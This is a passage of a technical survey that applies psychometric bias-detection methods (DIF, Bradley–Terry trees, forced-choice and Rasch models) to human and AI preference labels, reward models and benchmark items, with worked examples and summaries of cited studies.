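Here δ_g is the extra reliance on the cue in annotator group g. Cattelan's analysis of the university survey includes similar terms. On Thurstone's scale, speaking good French adds 0.65 to a student's score for Paris, good Spanish adds 0.83 to Barcelona and good Italian adds 1.00 to Milan. Ignoring ties, a student who would otherwise be equally likely to prefer Paris or another university would prefer Paris 74% of the time if they spoke good French. These terms have the same mathematical form as DIF, but hardly anyone would call them bias, since students have good reason to choose a university where they can speak the local language.

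### Adding presentation order and ties

People may favour the response that they see first. Sports statisticians deal with a similar problem when one team plays at home, and they add a term for home advantage. For preference pairs, the equivalent is

P(i beats j) = σ(q_i − q_j + β(c_i − c_j) + κo),

where o is 1 if response i appears first and −1 if it appears second. Suppose that many annotators compare the same two responses, and that one of the two wins 70% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. The log-odds are 0.847 and 0.405. Half of their sum, 0.63, is the advantage that the response has in either position. Half of their difference, 0.22, is κ, so the first of two equally attractive responses would win about 55.5% of the time.

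Developers can prevent order from distorting β by randomizing which response comes first. If the longer response always came first, an analyst could estimate only the sum β + κ, and one who left out the order term would mistake order bias for length bias. Length is harder to randomize because changing a response's length usually changes its content too.

Some comparisons end in a tie, and there are two common ways to model them. Write d for the whole difference in log-odds, including any cue and order terms. In Davidson's model of 1970,

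P(i wins) = e^(d/2) / T, P(tie) = ν / T, with T = e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν.

A larger ν makes ties more common, but the odds that i wins rather than j remain e^d. An analyst who discards the ties therefore still estimates the same β, only with less data.

Rao and Kupper's model of 1967 assumes that judges declare a tie when the difference they perceive falls below a threshold τ:

P(i wins) = σ(d − τ), P(j wins) = σ(−d − τ).

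If this model is right, discarding ties distorts the result. With d = 1 and τ = 0.5, response i wins 62% of the time, j wins 18%, and 20% of comparisons are ties. Dropping the ties gives an estimate of 1.23 for d, and counting each tie as half a win for each response gives 0.94. In the university survey, 26 of the 303 students had no preference between London and Paris. Under the threshold version of Thurstone's model, the estimated probabilities are 61% for London, 28% for Paris and 11% for no preference, and the universities rank in the same order as before.

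A model with more thresholds can handle graded answers. An eight-point scale, such as Anthropic's, has seven thresholds. If judges treat the two sides alike, the middle threshold is zero and the others are symmetric around it. Some people avoid the ends of a scale, so annotators can share the same preferences and still have different thresholds. Reducing the scale to a binary label discards information about preference strength but also removes this difference between annotators.

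Without the order term, all of these models assume consistent preferences. If i beats j at least half the time and j beats k at least half the time, then i must beat k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. Cattelan notes that choices can be systematically circular when different aspects of the options matter most in different comparisons. An annotator might judge by accuracy when one response has an obvious error and by length when neither does. The cue coefficient would then vary from pair to pair, much like non-uniform DIF, and a single β would be some average of the different values.

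### Trees that sort judges into groups

The model with δ_g requires the analyst to decide on the groups of annotators beforehand. Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis (2011), in *Accounting for Individual Differences in Bradley-Terry Models by Means of Recursive Partitioning*, developed a method that finds them in the data. It has four steps:

1. Fit one Bradley–Terry model to all the judges.
2. For each characteristic of the judges, such as age or sex, test whether the options' scores are stable across it.
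3. If any are unstable, split the judges on the characteristic with the strongest evidence of instability, at the point that most improves the fit.
4. Repeat the process within each new group until no test is significant or the groups are too small.

The result is a tree with a separate set of scores at the end of each branch.

The test in the second step uses each judge's deviations from the common model. When ties aren't allowed, the deviation for an option is the number of times the judge chose it minus the number of times the model expected. If the model expects a judge to choose an option in three of its five comparisons and the judge chooses it in all five, the deviation is +2. The analyst lines up the judges by age, for example, and adds up their deviations one after another. If preferences don't depend on age, the running total wanders around zero. If older judges have different tastes,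 the total drifts steadily away from zero and then turns back at about the age where tastes change. For a numerical characteristic, the test statistic is

S = max ‖W(t)‖² / (t(1 − t)),

where W(t) is the running total after a fraction t of the judges, standardized and with one component for each free parameter. The maximum is over all cutpoints that leave enough judges on both sides. The analyst fits the model only once for all the tests in a group, because a different characteristic changes only the order of the judges. Each judge also counts as one observation, so fifteen choices by the same person don't pass for fifteen independent pieces of evidence.

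Strobl and her co-authors tried the method on 192 people aged 15 to 77, half of them women. The participants saw photographs of the six finalists of a 2007 German television modelling contest, in all 15 possible pairs, and chose the more attractive woman in each. They also gave their age and sex and answered three questions about whether they knew the programme. Instability was strongest for age (S = 32.4, p = 0.0008), and the best cutpoint was 52 years. The method next split the people up to 52 into those who had watched the season regularly and those who hadn't, and then split the second group by sex.

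| Group of judges | Number | Barbara | Anni | Hana | Fiona | Mandy | Anja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 52, regular viewers | 35 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Up to 52, other men | 71 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Up to 52, other women | 56 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Over 52 | 30 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

The scores in each row add up to 1, apart from rounding. One finalist's chance of beating another is her score divided by the sum of both their scores. Regular viewers would therefore choose Hana over Barbara, who won the contest, 67% of the time, while people over 52 would do so 37% of the time.

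The preference for Hana among regular viewers resembles the effect of a spurious cue. The judges were supposed to assess attractiveness in a photograph, but Strobl and colleagues suggest that regular viewers may have responded to the finalists' personalities, which they knew from television. If so, information that was not in the photographs affected the labels. The data can't rule out that regular viewers have different tastes in looks. The split at age 52 is probably a difference in taste, so it makes little sense to call either age group biased.

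The method also produced a tree from the survey of Vienna students, splitting them by language skills and field of study. Among students with good French and poor Italian, those specializing in commerce preferred Paris to London (0.42 to 0.33), and the rest preferred London (0.40 to 0.23). The tree's most striking group, which strongly preferred Barcelona, had only eight students, and Strobl and colleagues had set the minimum group size at five. They recommend a stricter significance level for very large samples, where the usual 5% level can produce an overly complicated tree.

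A tree fitted to preference labels could find groups of annotators who rank the same chatbots differently. To find groups who differ in their reliance on length, the analyst would need to test the stability of β instead of the stability of individual options' scores. Strobl and colleagues left features of the options to future work, and Cattelan thinks the extension is feasible. Suppose half the annotators have a β of 0.9 and the other half a β of zero. A tree could separate them if some recorded characteristic, such as experience, distinguished the two halves. If all the annotators had a β of 0.44, there would be no difference in β for the tree to detect, although the bias in the pooled labels would be about the same. The method can also split annotators who have no bias. A tree might separate careless annotators from careful ones, because careless annotators choose more randomly, which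 shrinks the gaps between all the scores.

### Statements that appeal more to one group

Personality questionnaires are another source of comparative data. A job applicant who responds to each statement separately can agree with all the flattering ones. Many questionnaires therefore use a forced-choice format, in which the applicant picks the statement that fits them best from a block of two or more. The statements in a block often concern different traits, such as diligence and sociability.

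Wang, Qiu and colleagues, in *Item response theory models for ipsative tests with multidimensional pairwise comparison items*, developed a Rasch model for choices between two statements. In simplified form, when statement s concerns trait A and statement t concerns trait B,

log-odds(s over t) = (θ_A + u_s) − (θ_B + u_t).

The θs are the person's levels of the two traits, and the utilities u_s and u_t describe how attractive each statement is to people in general. "I always finish what I start" might have a higher utility than "I sometimes enjoy parties", even among people who are equally diligent and sociable.

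A statement's utility can differ between groups of people with the same traits. Qiu and Wang (2021), in *Assessment of differential statement functioning in ipsative tests with multidimensional forced-choice items*, call this differential statement functioning. Because choices reveal only differences between utilities, the analyst needs an assumption that links the two groups' scales. Qiu and Wang adapted three methods, each with its own assumption:

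- The equal-mean-utility method assumes that the average utility of all the statements is the same in both groups.
- The all-other-statement method tests one statement at a time and assumes that all the others have the same utilities in both groups.
- The constant-statement method assumes this only for a fixed set of anchor statements and tests the rest against them.

A small example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose that a test has four statements, and that statement A has a utility 0.80 higher in the focal group while the other three have the same utilities in both groups. With enough data, the methods would report approximately these differences:

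| Statement | True difference | Equal mean utility | All other statements | Constant statement, anchor D | Constant statement, anchor A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 (assumed) |
| B | 0 | −0.20 | −0.27 | 0 | −0.80 |
| C | 0 | −0.20 | −0.27 | 0 | −0.80 |
| D | 0 | −0.20 | −0.27 | 0 (assumed) | −0.80 |

The equal-mean-utility method spreads the effect of statement A over all four statements. The all-other-statement method gets A right but finds false differences in the other three, because it compares each of them with a set that includes A. The constant-statement method gives the right answer if the anchor is sound, but a very wrong one if it isn't.

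Qiu and Wang's simulations fit this pattern. All three methods estimated the utilities and group differences well when no statement functioned differently between the groups, but only the constant-statement method gave accurate estimates when one or more did. It performed well when the anchor statements in fact had equal utilities, and more anchor statements gave it more power. The other two methods are therefore poor tools for finding biased statements unless the biases are small or cancel out.

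In preference data, chatbots could take the place of the statements. Suppose experts and crowd workers both compare answers from the same four chatbots, one of which tends to flatter users. If that chatbot does better against the other three with crowd workers than with experts, a test for differential statement functioning could detect the difference. The analyst would need at least one chatbot that appeals equally to both groups as an anchor. Even then, the result wouldn't identify flattery as the cause, because the chatbot might also make errors that only experts notice.

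### Tests of whole blocks

Many forced-choice questionnaires use blocks of three statements, and analysts often describe the choices with a Thurstonian item response model, which Anna Brown and Alberto Maydeu-Olivares introduced in 2011. A statement's appeal to a particular person is

t_s = μ_s + λ_s η + ε_s,

where η is the person's level of the trait, μ_s is the statement's average utility, λ_s is its loading (how strongly its appeal depends on the trait) and ε_s is random variation. The person prefers s to another statement when t_s is larger than the other statement's appeal. As *Detecting DIF in Forced-Choice Assessments*, a plan for a simulation study, explains, a group difference in μ produces uniform DIF and a difference in λ produces non-uniform DIF.

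Lee, Joo and Stark (2021), in *Detecting DIF in multidimensional forced choice measures*, tested each block as a unit. A ranking of three statements contains three paired comparisons, and each comparison has a threshold that depends on the difference between two average utilities. They used a Wald statistic, which extends Lord's test from two parameters to six, to test whether the three loadings and three thresholds each have the same values in both groups. A value above 12.59 is significant at the 5% level. Testing the whole block makes sense because group differences in single statements can cancel out or add up. If two statements both gain 0.5 in utility in the focal group, the choice between them doesn't change, but if one gains 0.5 and the other loses 0.5, the gap between them changes by a full point. Likewise, flattery largely cancels out when both responses in a preference pair contain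 it, but has its full effect when only one does.

Lee and colleagues compared two ways of putting the groups on a common scale. In the free-baseline approach, the analyst holds a few anchor blocks equal across groups and estimates the rest separately in each group. In the constrained-baseline approach, the analyst holds every block equal except the one under test. The free baseline correctly identified blocks with DIF more than 95% of the time in most conditions. The constrained baseline was far less accurate, probably because blocks with DIF contaminate the standard of comparison, as they do in the all-other-statement method.

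That study assumed that analysts know which blocks are free of DIF, which they usually don't. Plantz (2024), in *Advancing Validity Evidence and Methodology for Forced-Choice Assessment*, ran 336 simulated conditions, some of which included blocks with DIF among the anchors. The free baseline method again worked well when all the anchors were free of DIF, but when some had DIF, false alarms rose greatly and the power to detect real DIF became inconsistent. Plantz concluded that the field still lacks a dependable method for detecting DIF in forced-choice tests.

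Preference labels would fit this model if annotators ranked several responses to each prompt. The traits would then be the annotators' general tastes, such as how much they value accuracy or friendliness. The test could find prompts on which two groups of annotators choose differently even when their general tastes match. However, in these simulations hundreds of people all answer the same 10 or 20 blocks, while preference datasets often have thousands of pairs with a single label for each.

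*A framework for detecting both main effect and interactive DIF* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combines the block test with trees. For each block, the method tries every respondent characteristic and every possible cutpoint, splits the sample where the Wald statistic is largest, and then searches for further splits within each part. It can therefore find DIF that exists only for a combination of characteristics. In simulations with two yes-or-no characteristics, it did about as well as the ordinary block test when each characteristic had a separate effect, and better when the effect depended on the combination.

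Liu and colleagues also analysed 1,276 Chinese university students' answers to a mindfulness questionnaire with 13 blocks. They used three blocks as anchors and examined the other ten for DIF by sex and by rural or urban household registration. Both methods flagged the same four blocks, and the tree flagged one more. On that block, the average effect size for the urban-rural difference was small among men (0.13) but larger among women (0.60). A comparison of all urban with all rural students had missed the difference among women.

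Trying so many splits increases the risk of false alarms, so Liu and colleagues tightened the significance level and required a minimum effect size. In the simulations with a continuous characteristic, this reduced false alarms without a significant loss of power. For characteristics with several ordered levels, they recommend more than 500 respondents in each subgroup.

For preference labels, such a tree could show that response length affects annotators' choices only when they are both inexperienced and working quickly. Separate tests for experience and speed might each find only a weak effect. The analyst would need a record of who produced each label and how long they took, and enough annotators with each combination of experience and speed.

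## What counts as the test-taker, the item and the group

An exam has people who answer, questions that they answer and groups to which they belong. A preference dataset has prompts, responses, annotators and labels, and it isn't obvious which of these corresponds to the person taking the exam. The analyst has to decide before running any statistic, because the same labels can show strong DIF under one choice and none under another. At least four choices are reasonable:

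| Test-takers | Items | Groups | DIF would mean that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | Comparisons | Long and short responses | Long responses win more often than equally good short ones |
| Annotators | Preference pairs | Annotators' backgrounds | Equally skilled annotators from two backgrounds choose differently on a pair |
| Language models | Prompts | Developers or languages | Equally capable models from two developers do unequally well on a prompt |
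| Sources of labels, such as people and a reward model | Preference pairs | The sources themselves | Two sources that agree on quality still label a pair differently |

The invented set of 1,000 preference pairs can test all four. The longer response is better in 600 of the pairs. Annotators pick the better response 85% of the time when it is longer and 70% of the time when it is shorter, so the cue coefficient β is 0.44. Ideally, an analysis would find this bias toward longer responses.

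### Responses as test-takers

If responses take the test, each comparison is a question, and a response answers it correctly by winning. Length defines the groups, as sex or first language does in an exam. Because the example stipulates which response is better, the analyst can match the 2,000 responses on that:

| | Long responses that win | Short responses that win | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
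| Better response in the pair | 510 of 600 | 280 of 400 | 2.43 |
| Worse response in the pair | 120 of 400 | 90 of 600 | 2.43 |

This analysis finds the bias, but the logarithm of 2.43 is 0.89, which is twice β. Every pair in these data has one long and one short response, so the cue difference c_i − c_j is 1 for one group and −1 for the other. An analyst who forgot to halve the result would report an absolute D of 2.09, enough for ETS's category C, when β corresponds to 1.03. The usual formula also makes the standard error about 30% too small, because it treats the two responses in a pair as independent when the result for one determines the result for the other.

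Real preference data don't include a column recording which response is better. In an exam, the total score fills this gap, but most responses in a preference dataset appear in only one comparison. For example, *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, where each of 100,000 queries has two chatbots' answers and one user's verdict. A response that appears only once has no other comparisons from which to compute a score. If the score includes the comparison under study, every response with a score of 1 has won and every response with a score of 0 has lost, so both sums in the Mantel–Haenszel formula are zero and the odds ratio is 0/0.

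Each item is a comparison between only two responses, whereas hundreds of people answer the same exam question. The analyst therefore has to pool comparisons instead of testing them one at a time. A positive result concerns the labelling as a whole, so the analyst can't respond by removing a single item, as a test developer can when an exam question shows DIF.

Separate ratings of each response can supply the missing score. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, analysed 6,312 ratings that 15 people gave to summaries of news articles, using a dataset from OpenAI. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models, and the raters scored them for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used a many-facet Rasch model, which extends the Rasch model to ratings and raters:

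log-odds(rating k rather than k − 1) = θ_n − δ_i − ρ_j − τ_jk.

Here θ_n is the quality of summary n, δ_i is how hard it is to score well on criterion i, ρ_j is the severity of rater j, and τ_jk is that rater's threshold for giving a score of k. Many summaries had only one rater, but the model could still separate quality from severity because the raters overlapped on other summaries and articles.

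Adjusting for the raters changed the ranking of the sources. Two models trained on examples of good summaries had the highest raw averages among the language models, but after the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked highest, ahead of the human-written summaries. One of these two models had received many of its ratings from severe raters. However, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish couldn't estimate a joint model, so they fitted a separate one for each source, and the new ranking also depends on whether the separate scales are comparable.

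Once each response has a score, the analyst can test whether a rater favours one group of responses, which psychometricians call differential rater functioning. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, tested for it using social media comments that people had already rated for hatefulness in a ten-question survey. Nine language models answered the same survey about 5,990 of the comments. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed each comment's score at the value from the human ratings, then added a term for each combination of model and group that the comments targeted, such as women or Muslims. The term is zero if the model rates comments targeting that group as the human scale predicts.

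Of the 126 terms, 82 were statistically significant, whereas chance would produce about 13 at the 10% level, the loosest that Sachdeva and Boudol mark. All nine models were more likely to rate comments about Muslims as hateful than the human scores predicted. The same design would work with long and short responses in place of the targeted groups, but it would detect only the part of a length bias that the human raters didn't share.

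### Annotators as test-takers

Annotators seem a more natural choice of test-taker, because they are people who answer questions. Each preference pair is then an item, and the groups might be experienced and new annotators. The analysis needs several annotators from each group to label the same pairs, and a reference answer for each pair to score their labels against. AIMS's *Preference Dissection*, a Stanford-hosted version of another group's dataset, has this layout. Its items are 5,239 preference pairs, and in place of annotators it has about 32 AI judges, which are language models prompted to evaluate responses.

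Suppose that many experienced and many new annotators label all 1,000 of the invented pairs. They might all rely on length to the same degree, or only the new ones might:

| Annotators | Right when the longer response is better | Right when the shorter response is better | Right overall | Choose the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, β = 0.44 | 85% | 70% | 79% | 63% |
| Experienced only, β = 0 | 78% | 78% | 78% | 56% |
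| New only, β = 0.89 | 90% | 60% | 78% | 70% |

If every annotator has a β of 0.44, experienced and new annotators have the same chance of choosing the longer response in every pair, so there is no DIF. The bias makes pairs in which the shorter response is better harder for both groups, just as a confusing exam question can be hard for everybody. A developer could find no DIF by sex, age, country or experience and still train a reward model on labels that strongly favour length.

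If only the new annotators are biased, the pooled labels look almost the same, with the longer response winning 63% of the time, but there is now large DIF in both directions. New annotators have 2.4 times the odds of being right that experienced annotators have when the longer response is better, and the ratio is reversed when the shorter one is better. The two groups are equally accurate overall, so comparing their overall accuracy would miss the difference.

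This result depends on scoring each choice as right or wrong. An analyst without reference answers might count how often each annotator chooses the longer response and match annotators on that total. The new annotators' extra 0.89 in log-odds is the same in every pair, so it would raise their total and be treated as a higher level of the construct. No single pair would then show DIF, and the bias would be classed as what testing calls impact. Reference answers can cause a similar problem if they come from a majority vote of annotators who share the bias, because choices that follow the bias would be scored as correct.

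Most studies that measure human or AI judges themselves have looked at ratings rather than choices, and have found large differences in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam. The average marks of the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points out of 1,000, although the models' correlations with human marks all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Replacing a model with another version from the same provider shifted the marks by up to 133 points. Sachdeva and Boudol found that all nine of their models were more likely than the median human rater to mark comments as hateful.

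A judge's severity cancels out when the same judge compares both responses in a preference pair, but it would matter if a developer built pairs from separate scores given by different judges. Judges can also differ in other habits when they compare pairs. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. When annotators compared pairs, the share of wins for option A ranged from 52.8% to 70.0% across annotators, and the share of ties ranged from zero to 25.7%.

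A judge can also be severe on some questions and lenient on others, which is closer to DIF. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of language model and survey question, and 30 of the 90 terms were significant at the 10% level, compared with about nine expected by chance. Relative to their overall severity, all the models were unusually ready to call a comment hate speech, but most were reluctant to say that it dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. After reading examples, Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models took the severe questions more literally than people did.

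Even a single AI judge can give different ratings when its prompt is reworded. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) used an item response model for graded answers to test whether judges' measurements stay stable under such changes, and treated agreement with people as a separate matter. Someone using AI judges as test-takers would want to check for this stability first, because an unstable judge could appear to show DIF when only the prompt had changed.

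### Language models as test-takers

Researchers who study benchmarks usually treat language models as the test-takers and prompts as the items. A model passes an item by answering it correctly or, in preference data, by writing the preferred response. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that different items can systematically favour different models. Its method places models and items in a shared space, so it can describe these patterns without predefined groups. A DIF analysis does need groups, usually based on who developed the models or the language of the questions.

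This arrangement can hide the length bias in the invented data. If one developer's models wrote all the longer responses, length would add 0.44 to their log-odds on every prompt and raise their overall win rate. After matching on that rate, the analysis would flag no prompt. If the same models wrote longer responses to only half of the prompts, and both developers' responses to the rest were equally long, the analysis would report an advantage of about 0.22 on the first half and a disadvantage of about the same size on the second. The disadvantage would be an artefact, because nothing in those comparisons favours either developer.

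In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) used language as the group. They gave about 100 language models two benchmarks in translation, MGSM (school mathematics problems in 11 languages) and Global MMLU (multiple-choice questions in seven). For each benchmark, they used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages as anchors, then tested whether each remaining item was harder or easier than in English.

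| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Tested items with significant DIF, average over languages | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34–63% | 21–69% |
| Average shift in difficulty, in log-odds | 1.14 | 1.50 |

Swahili had the highest rate on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM. Among the flagged items, the chance of a correct answer shifts by about 38 percentage points on average. The percentages of flagged items leave out the anchors. If the anchors are free of DIF, the shares of all items are about 36% and 24%.

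Dhar and colleagues tested the same models in every language, so their "groups" differ only in language. In an ordinary DIF study, the reference and focal groups are different people, who may differ in many ways besides the one of interest. Using the same models makes it easier to attribute a shift to the translation or to the models' command of the language. An analyst could study a cue such as length in the same way, by giving the same judge two versions of a response that differ only in length.

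Differences between developers are harder to interpret. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, grouped models into five families, such as Llama and Qwen, according to their names. Their model for whether a language model answers item i correctly is

log-odds(right) = η_im + b_i + δ_if,

where η_im describes how well model m's general profile of abilities suits the item, b_i is how easy the item is, and δ_if is what remains for family f. They estimated these terms from models uploaded by half of the accounts in their data and kept the half of the items with the least DIF. They then used those items to rank models from the other accounts, so no model influenced the choice of its own test.

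Removing items with DIF barely changed the overall rankings. But on four of the five benchmarks, it reversed the order of 30.9–47.1% of pairs of models from different families whose scores were within one percentage point of each other. Removing the same number of items at random reversed 11.4–25.2% of these pairs. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, removing items with DIF made no more difference than removing random ones.

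Family differences don't explain all of these reversals, because pairs of models from the same family also swapped places more often than with random tests, by about 10 percentage points on the same four benchmarks. No family benefited consistently. Zheng and Yang had two language models read 250 items with high DIF and 250 comparable ones, without telling them which were which. This revealed no type of content that reliably distinguished the two sets, so even DIF that recurs in new models may have no obvious cause.

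These studies need hundreds of models or very consistent data. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that benchmark data often don't meet the conditions of human testing. Zheng and Yang mention two such problems: small numbers of models and abilities that aren't normally distributed. A preference dataset with responses from ten chatbots would have only ten test-takers, however many labels it contained.

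### Sources of labels as groups

Developers often replace human labels with those of a reward model or an AI judge, and may want to know whether the replacement relies on the same cues as people do. For this comparison, people are one group and the model or judge is the other, and both label the same preference pairs.

In the invented data, annotators have a β of 0.44. A reward model that learns their labels perfectly will have the same β, so the comparison will show no DIF. If the reward model exaggerates the bias, with a β of 0.80, the longer of two equally good responses wins 69% of the time according to the reward model and 61% according to the annotators. The analysis can find the difference of 0.36, but not the 0.44 they share. To find the whole bias, the analyst would need labels from people who ignored length.

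*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) uses the method in the standard way to compare students with six chatbots on a 22-question chemistry test and a 40-question university entrance exam. Each chatbot took each test 20 times. For each question, the analysis matched students and chatbots on how many of the other questions they answered correctly. Logistic regression, with a minimum effect size, flagged 10 questions on each test. Mantel–Haenszel flagged 17 on the chemistry test and 29 on the entrance exam.

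To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random samples of students and repeated the analysis 50 times. Mantel–Haenszel flagged many questions once or twice and some up to five times, and the researchers concluded that the method was too noisy to use alone. That judgement seems harsh, since a test at the 5% level should flag a question with no DIF about 2.5 times in 50. Logistic regression never flagged an entrance exam question, but it flagged three chemistry questions at least eight times each. Performance on all three was almost unrelated to performance on the rest of the test, so Zeinfeld and colleagues recommend excluding such questions.

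Two chemistry experts then read most of the flagged chemistry questions. The questions that favoured chatbots rewarded applying rules strictly, such as tracking a solution's concentration through several steps. Those that favoured students often depended on diagrams or subtle wording. On one question about a diagram, 92% of students but only 48% of chatbot attempts were correct.

The main weakness of this design is that it treats 20 attempts by one chatbot as 20 independent test-takers. The attempts share the same training and are likely to contain the same mistakes, so the statistical tests probably overstate the evidence about chatbots in general. The problem is worse for a reward model, which normally gives the same response the same score every time. Repeating the measurement adds no information, so an analyst who wants to generalize needs several reward models.

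Maia Polo and colleagues avoid the need for repeated test-takers by asking about one AI judge at a time and using the probability that the judge assigns to each possible label. With the notation adapted, they assume that

judge's score = a × human score + γ × cue difference.

The constant a allows the judge's preferences to be stronger or weaker than people's, and γ is the judge's extra reliance on the cue. People's underlying scores can't be observed, so the method rearranges the equation to predict human labels from the judge's score and the cues. The judge's score is then the matching criterion, like the test score T in logistic regression.

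Maia Polo and colleagues tested six judges on a sample of 5,000 Chatbot Arena queries. Per standard deviation of the cue, γ ranged from −0.54 to −2.05 for length and from 0.25 to 0.77 for bold text. Every judge gave less credit for length and more for bold text than users did. The judges may still have favored long responses, only less than users did. Noise in a judge's scores could also produce part of the length result. If users prefer long responses for good reasons and the judge's score captures users' preferences imprecisely, length will help to predict the human label even when the judge has no bias. On technical queries alone, there were no significant differences, although the sample was smaller.

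Two sources can agree about quality and still respond differently to individual cases. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate many-facet Rasch models to the ratings that eight people and 17 AI judges gave 1,600 summaries. The two sets of quality estimates had a correlation of 0.37. To estimate how hard each summary was to judge on each criterion, Cong and colleagues measured how far its ratings differed from the model's predictions. On this measure, the correlation between people and AI judges was only 0.15.

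Restricting the analysis to three expert raters and the seven larger judges raised the rank correlation for quality to 0.69, but the correlation for difficulty was 0.09. Part of this gap may be noise, because a few ratings per summary give a poor estimate of how much the ratings vary. The differences between criteria are more informative. The AI judges had more trouble than people judging whether a summary was consistent with its article, and less trouble judging whether it was coherent.

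### Which arrangement suits which question

A developer who suspects that some annotators rely on length more than others should treat the annotators as test-takers and have several people from each group label the same pairs. Language models are the natural test-takers for checking whether a benchmark or a set of prompts favours one developer's models, or changes its meaning in translation. Comparing sources of labels is a good way to check whether a reward model or AI judge has biases beyond those of the people it replaces. Bharadwaj and colleagues found such biases for several cues.

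None of these comparisons can rule out a bias that everyone shares. To test whether length sways the labels, the analyst has to treat responses as test-takers and compare long responses with equally good short ones. Most responses appear in only one preference comparison, so the analyst needs a measure of quality from outside that comparison.

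## Choosing what to match on

A poor matching criterion can make a fair question look biased or hide bias in an unfair one. In preference data, each possible criterion adds its own error to the estimate of the cue coefficient β.

### Internal and external criteria

An internal criterion comes from the same answers that the analyst is testing for DIF. It may be the total score, the score on every question except the one under study, or an ability estimate from an item response model. The ability estimate gives more weight to questions that separate strong examinees from weak ones, except under the Rasch model, which weights all questions equally, so people with the same total score get the same estimate.

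An external criterion comes from outside the test being analysed, such as another test or a teacher's assessment. *Validation of a mobility item bank for older patients in primary care* matched patients on their answers to the item bank itself, and also on two external criteria, a questionnaire about physical functioning (the PF-10) and a set of physical tests (the SPPB). For the question about walking for 15 minutes without stopping, the DIF estimate was −0.07 (p = 0.08) with the internal criterion, −0.09 (p = 0.04) with the questionnaire and −0.12 (p = 0.02) with the physical tests. These estimates are similar, but an analyst who applied the 5% level mechanically would have called the question fair with the internal criterion and biased with either external one.

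A good external criterion is often hard to find. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, points out that someone with a perfect measure of reasoning ability would not need a reasoning benchmark. Likewise, a developer who could measure the quality of every response would have little need for preference labels.

Among internal criteria, it may seem wise to leave the studied question out of the score, so that a biased question can't affect its own test. This usually makes the results worse. Suppose that a test has two equally difficult questions with no bias. Strong examinees have an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, and weak examinees have a 40% chance. Three quarters of the reference group are strong, compared with one quarter of the focal group. The analyst is testing question 1:

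| People compared | Reference group right on question 1 | Focal group right on question 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Those who got question 2 right | 74% | 56% |
| Those who got question 2 wrong | 60% | 44% |
| Those who got exactly one of the two right | 50% | 50% |

Matching on question 2 alone produces large false DIF in favour of the reference group. Among people who got question 2 right, 86% of the reference group are strong but only 40% of the focal group are, so the comparison is still between people of unequal ability. Matching on the total removes the gap. (People who got both questions right or both wrong provide no information, because their total determines their answer to question 1.)

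Tan, Xiang and colleagues (2010), in *The Value of the Studied Item in the Matching Criterion*, found the same bias in simulations of longer tests. Leaving the studied question out of the matching criterion favoured the abler group under every condition they tried, while including it gave less biased estimates and a more accurate false-alarm rate. *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments* also recommends including the studied question when analysing medical questionnaires.

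### Why matching on a score can fail

Matching on the total score worked in that example because the questions were equally good at separating strong examinees from weak ones. Suppose instead that strong examinees have a 90% chance on question 1 and weak ones have a 30% chance, while question 2 stays as it was. Neither question is biased, but among people with exactly one right answer, 58% of the reference group and 44% of the focal group got question 1 right. Question 1 therefore appears to favour the reference group, and question 2 the focal group, by the same amount.

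The error can also hide a real bias. If question 1 were easier for the focal group by 0.62 in log-odds, the two effects would cancel and neither question would show DIF.

Meredith and Millsap (1992), in *On the Misuse of Manifest Variables in the Detection of Measurement Bias*, set out the general problem. Let Y be the answer to a question, W the construct and Z the observed score that stands in for it. A question is unbiased if people from different groups with the same W have the same chance of each answer. An analyst who can't observe W checks instead whether people with the same Z have the same chance. If Z leaves out the studied question, and the construct alone links Z to the answer, then for group g

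P_g(Y | Z) = Σ P_g(Y | W) × P_g(W | Z),

where the sum runs over the levels of the construct. Bias is a difference between groups in P_g(Y | W). But the result also depends on P_g(W | Z), the mix of ability levels among people with the same score. In the first example, the reference group's 74% is 0.86 × 80% + 0.14 × 40%, and the focal group's 56% is 0.40 × 80% + 0.60 × 40%. The chances of 80% and 40% are the same in both groups, and only the mix differs.

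The two definitions of fairness are closely linked if the score Z is Bayes sufficient for the construct W, which means that Z contains all the information in the answers about W. Under the Rasch model, the total score has this property, because an estimate of a person's ability depends on how many questions the person got right, but not on which ones. When questions differ in discrimination, a right answer to a highly discriminating question is stronger evidence of ability, and that information is lost in the plain total. Bayes sufficiency also holds in long tests under certain conditions, roughly because the other answers already determine ability so well that one more adds almost nothing.

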